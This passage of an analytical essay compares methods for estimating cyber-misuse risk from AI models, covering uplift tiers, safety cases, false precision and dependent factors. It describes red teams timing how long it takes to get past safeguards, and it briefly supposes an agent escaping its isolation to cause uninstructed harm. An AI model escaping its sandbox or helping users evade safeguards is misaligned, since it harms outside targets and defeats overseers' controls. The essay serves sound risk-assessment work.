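In this template, a model provides uplift if it lets an actor perform as well as someone in a higher tier. Evaluators first measure how well people in neighboring tiers do on practice tasks with only internet search. They use the results to choose a score that separates the tiers, then test whether people in the lower tier can reach it with the model's help. This makes a test score easier to interpret than a bare percentage, because it can be compared with the difference between two tiers.

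Under this definition, no model could count as uplifting a well-resourced state, because the state is already in the highest tier. Yet state teams account for most of the added harm in the example. The definition also excludes attackers who do the same thing more often, because their tier doesn't change. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this second gap and call for a broader account of uplift that includes the number and scale of attacks.

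They also advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. If an AI model can't help with these, they consider it unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is a sensible way to clear a weak model quickly, though it is riskier for a stronger one, which might help an expert team but not beginners.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, concentrate on a single kind of actor and describe that actor's behavior in more detail. Their novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer then makes its estimate in several steps:

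1. Experts estimate how the chance of success rises with the time a novice spends, and how much time novices are willing to spend. Together these give the existing risk without the AI assistant.
2. The developer repeats the estimate for an assistant that answers every request.
3. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, records how long it takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer adds time for obstacles such as account bans.
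4. The developer uses those times to estimate the risk with safeguards in place, subtracts the existing risk, and compares the difference with a limit on expected harm.

If getting past the safeguards takes six weeks and the answers save only four, most novices would do better without the assistant. Measuring safeguards in time is more informative than a refusal rate because it accounts for the chance that attackers may give up. This result applies only to novices, so the developer has to argue separately that the assistant doesn't create the same kind of risk when anyone else uses it. For a strong hacking model, that may be the hardest claim to defend.

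Clymer and colleagues state their assumptions explicitly, so an outsider who doubts the final estimate can say which assumption they dispute. One assumption is that the red team is on average more competent than real novices, has comparable resources and has good incentives. Another is that the test requests represent what novices would ask for.

An assumption about the attacker can also change what a developer needs to test. In the example used in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, the decision maker worries only about software developers who already work at a power plant or similar site. These insiders know the network, so testing whether a model can research the target from outside would reveal little. The evaluators test whether the model helps an attacker move from one machine to another undetected. For an outside attacker, they would also have to test whether it helps with the research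 and the initial break-in.

Murray and colleagues come closest to the proposed formula. They multiply the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the harm per success. They do this for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, using RAND's five tiers of attackers. They found that no single factor accounted for most of the uplift across the scenarios, which is a reason to estimate all four. Unlike the proposal, their models cover only misuse, and they assume that attackers have full access to the AI system. They suggest that, once safeguards become more reliable, the models should add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past them.

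Industry guidance in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also advises developers to write down their assumptions, such as the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, how capable the various attackers are, which vulnerabilities are in scope and what the attackers intend. Developers should revise these assumptions when they get new threat intelligence, test results or incident reports. The examples don't include how many attackers there are or how often they try, which decides whether A or B meets the limit.

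The Forum also found that its members' frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced ones. Microsoft's is a partial exception, because its Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert, well-resourced actor to use new strategies against hardened targets. The Forum suggests that the most skilled groups may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms, but it accepts that they could do great harm. In the example, a modest benefit to a few such teams outweighs a large benefit to a thousand criminals.

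### False precision

The $129 million total came from a set of guesses, although it looks like a measurement. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit for their template because they thought connecting test results to a numerical risk limit would suggest a rigor that was "currently not within reach". *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* prefers capability thresholds because experts can agree in advance on what would count as crossing one, and are then less likely to argue about it when the results arrive.

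The attempts so far give these critics good evidence. Murray and colleagues had human experts estimate only the ransomware scenario and used language models simulating experts for the rest. For ransomware, which both groups estimated, the humans predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the models did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

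Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how quickly doubts add up. They examined a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If confidence in each part is 95 percent, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70 percent. This assumes that the parts are independent, and several separate arguments for the same claim could support higher confidence. But few people could honestly claim 99.3 percent confidence about what foreign hackers will do next year.

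These are strong objections to treating a total as a fact, but weaker objections to calculating one. A developer that calls an uplift "significant" has also made assumptions about who will attack and how often, but readers can't see those assumptions. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that two risk models can give very different totals and still agree on which measure would help most. They think rough or low estimates may be good enough for setting priorities, while enforcing a limit may require deliberately high ones. In the example, a developer could use the table to choose A on safety grounds, but should claim that A meets the $50 million limit only if it does so at the highest number of state attempts the developer considers plausible.

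*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a compromise called semi-quantitative estimation, in which analysts assign numbers to qualitative judgments. A developer might use bands such as "1 to 10 attempts" and report the total as a band too. This would be more honest than reporting the total to three significant figures, provided the bands are narrow enough to show whether it is above or below the limit.

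An average can also hide the size of the worst outcome. With one state attempt, A adds only $3 million a year on average, but most of that comes from a 2 percentage point increase in the chance of a $100 million loss. Murray and colleagues note that decision makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. A developer could set a second limit on that chance.

### Factors that depend on one another

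The formula multiplies attempts by uplift as if the two had nothing to do with each other. In practice, states will probably try more often if the agent is more useful to them. Suppose the developer thinks two situations are equally likely under B. In one, the agent raises a state team's chance of success by 2 percentage points and states make one attempt. In the other, it raises the chance by 18 points and they make 19 attempts. The averages are 10 points and 10 attempts, which give the same $100 million as before. But the two situations give

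1 × 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million

19 × 0.18 × $100 million = $342 million

and their average is $172 million. Multiplying the averages understates the expected harm by about 40 percent. The developer can avoid this error by calculating the harm in each situation first and averaging afterwards.

Risk models with more factors have more connections between them to get wrong. Jackson and colleagues observe that five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45, yet most current risk models assume the factors are independent. They think this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. This is a good argument for keeping the formula short. Murray and colleagues partly address the problem by asking for the chance that each step of an attack succeeds given that the previous step did.

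Capability and permissions depend on each other too. The example assumes that an agent under A causes no uninstructed harm, which is true only if its isolation holds. With 10 state attempts, $29 million of expected harm from escapes would bring A up to the $50 million limit, and $108 million would make it as bad as B. The ranking of A and B is therefore again more reliable than the claim that A meets the limit.

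### Scenarios left out of the sum

Because a total covers only the listed scenarios, Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A total over the $50 million limit is therefore more informative than one under it. Adding the missing scenarios could only raise a total that is already over the limit, whereas a total of $21 million shows only that the listed risks are within it.

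The developer can reserve part of the limit for scenarios it hasn't listed. If it reserves $20 million, the listed scenarios may add at most $30 million. A still passes with 10 state attempts, but B now fails even with one. No calculation can determine the right size for the reserve, so the developer has to defend it as a judgment.

Goemans and colleagues' template deals separately with new kinds of cyberattack, which a developer can't test for in advance. The developer must show that it is watching for such attacks, that it will revise its safety case when it finds one, and that it can take the model offline quickly. They acknowledge that the harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and that the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

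A calculation like this one can supply evidence for a safety case. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the two as highly complementary, because a safety case is organized as a logical argument and a risk model as a sequence of events leading to harm. Both go out of date. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally wanted developers to update a risk model whenever the evidence changes, such as when a much more capable AI model is released or a new kind of attack is discovered, and not only on fixed dates. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing its safeguards after release and forecast the risk a month ahead, a period they chose arbitrarily to represent the time the developer needs to fix a problem.

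Restricting permissions reduces the risk from unlisted scenarios, which better estimates can't do. As long as its isolation holds, an agent without a network connection can't directly attack an outside company, even by a route nobody imagined. The $21 million total doesn't include this advantage of A.
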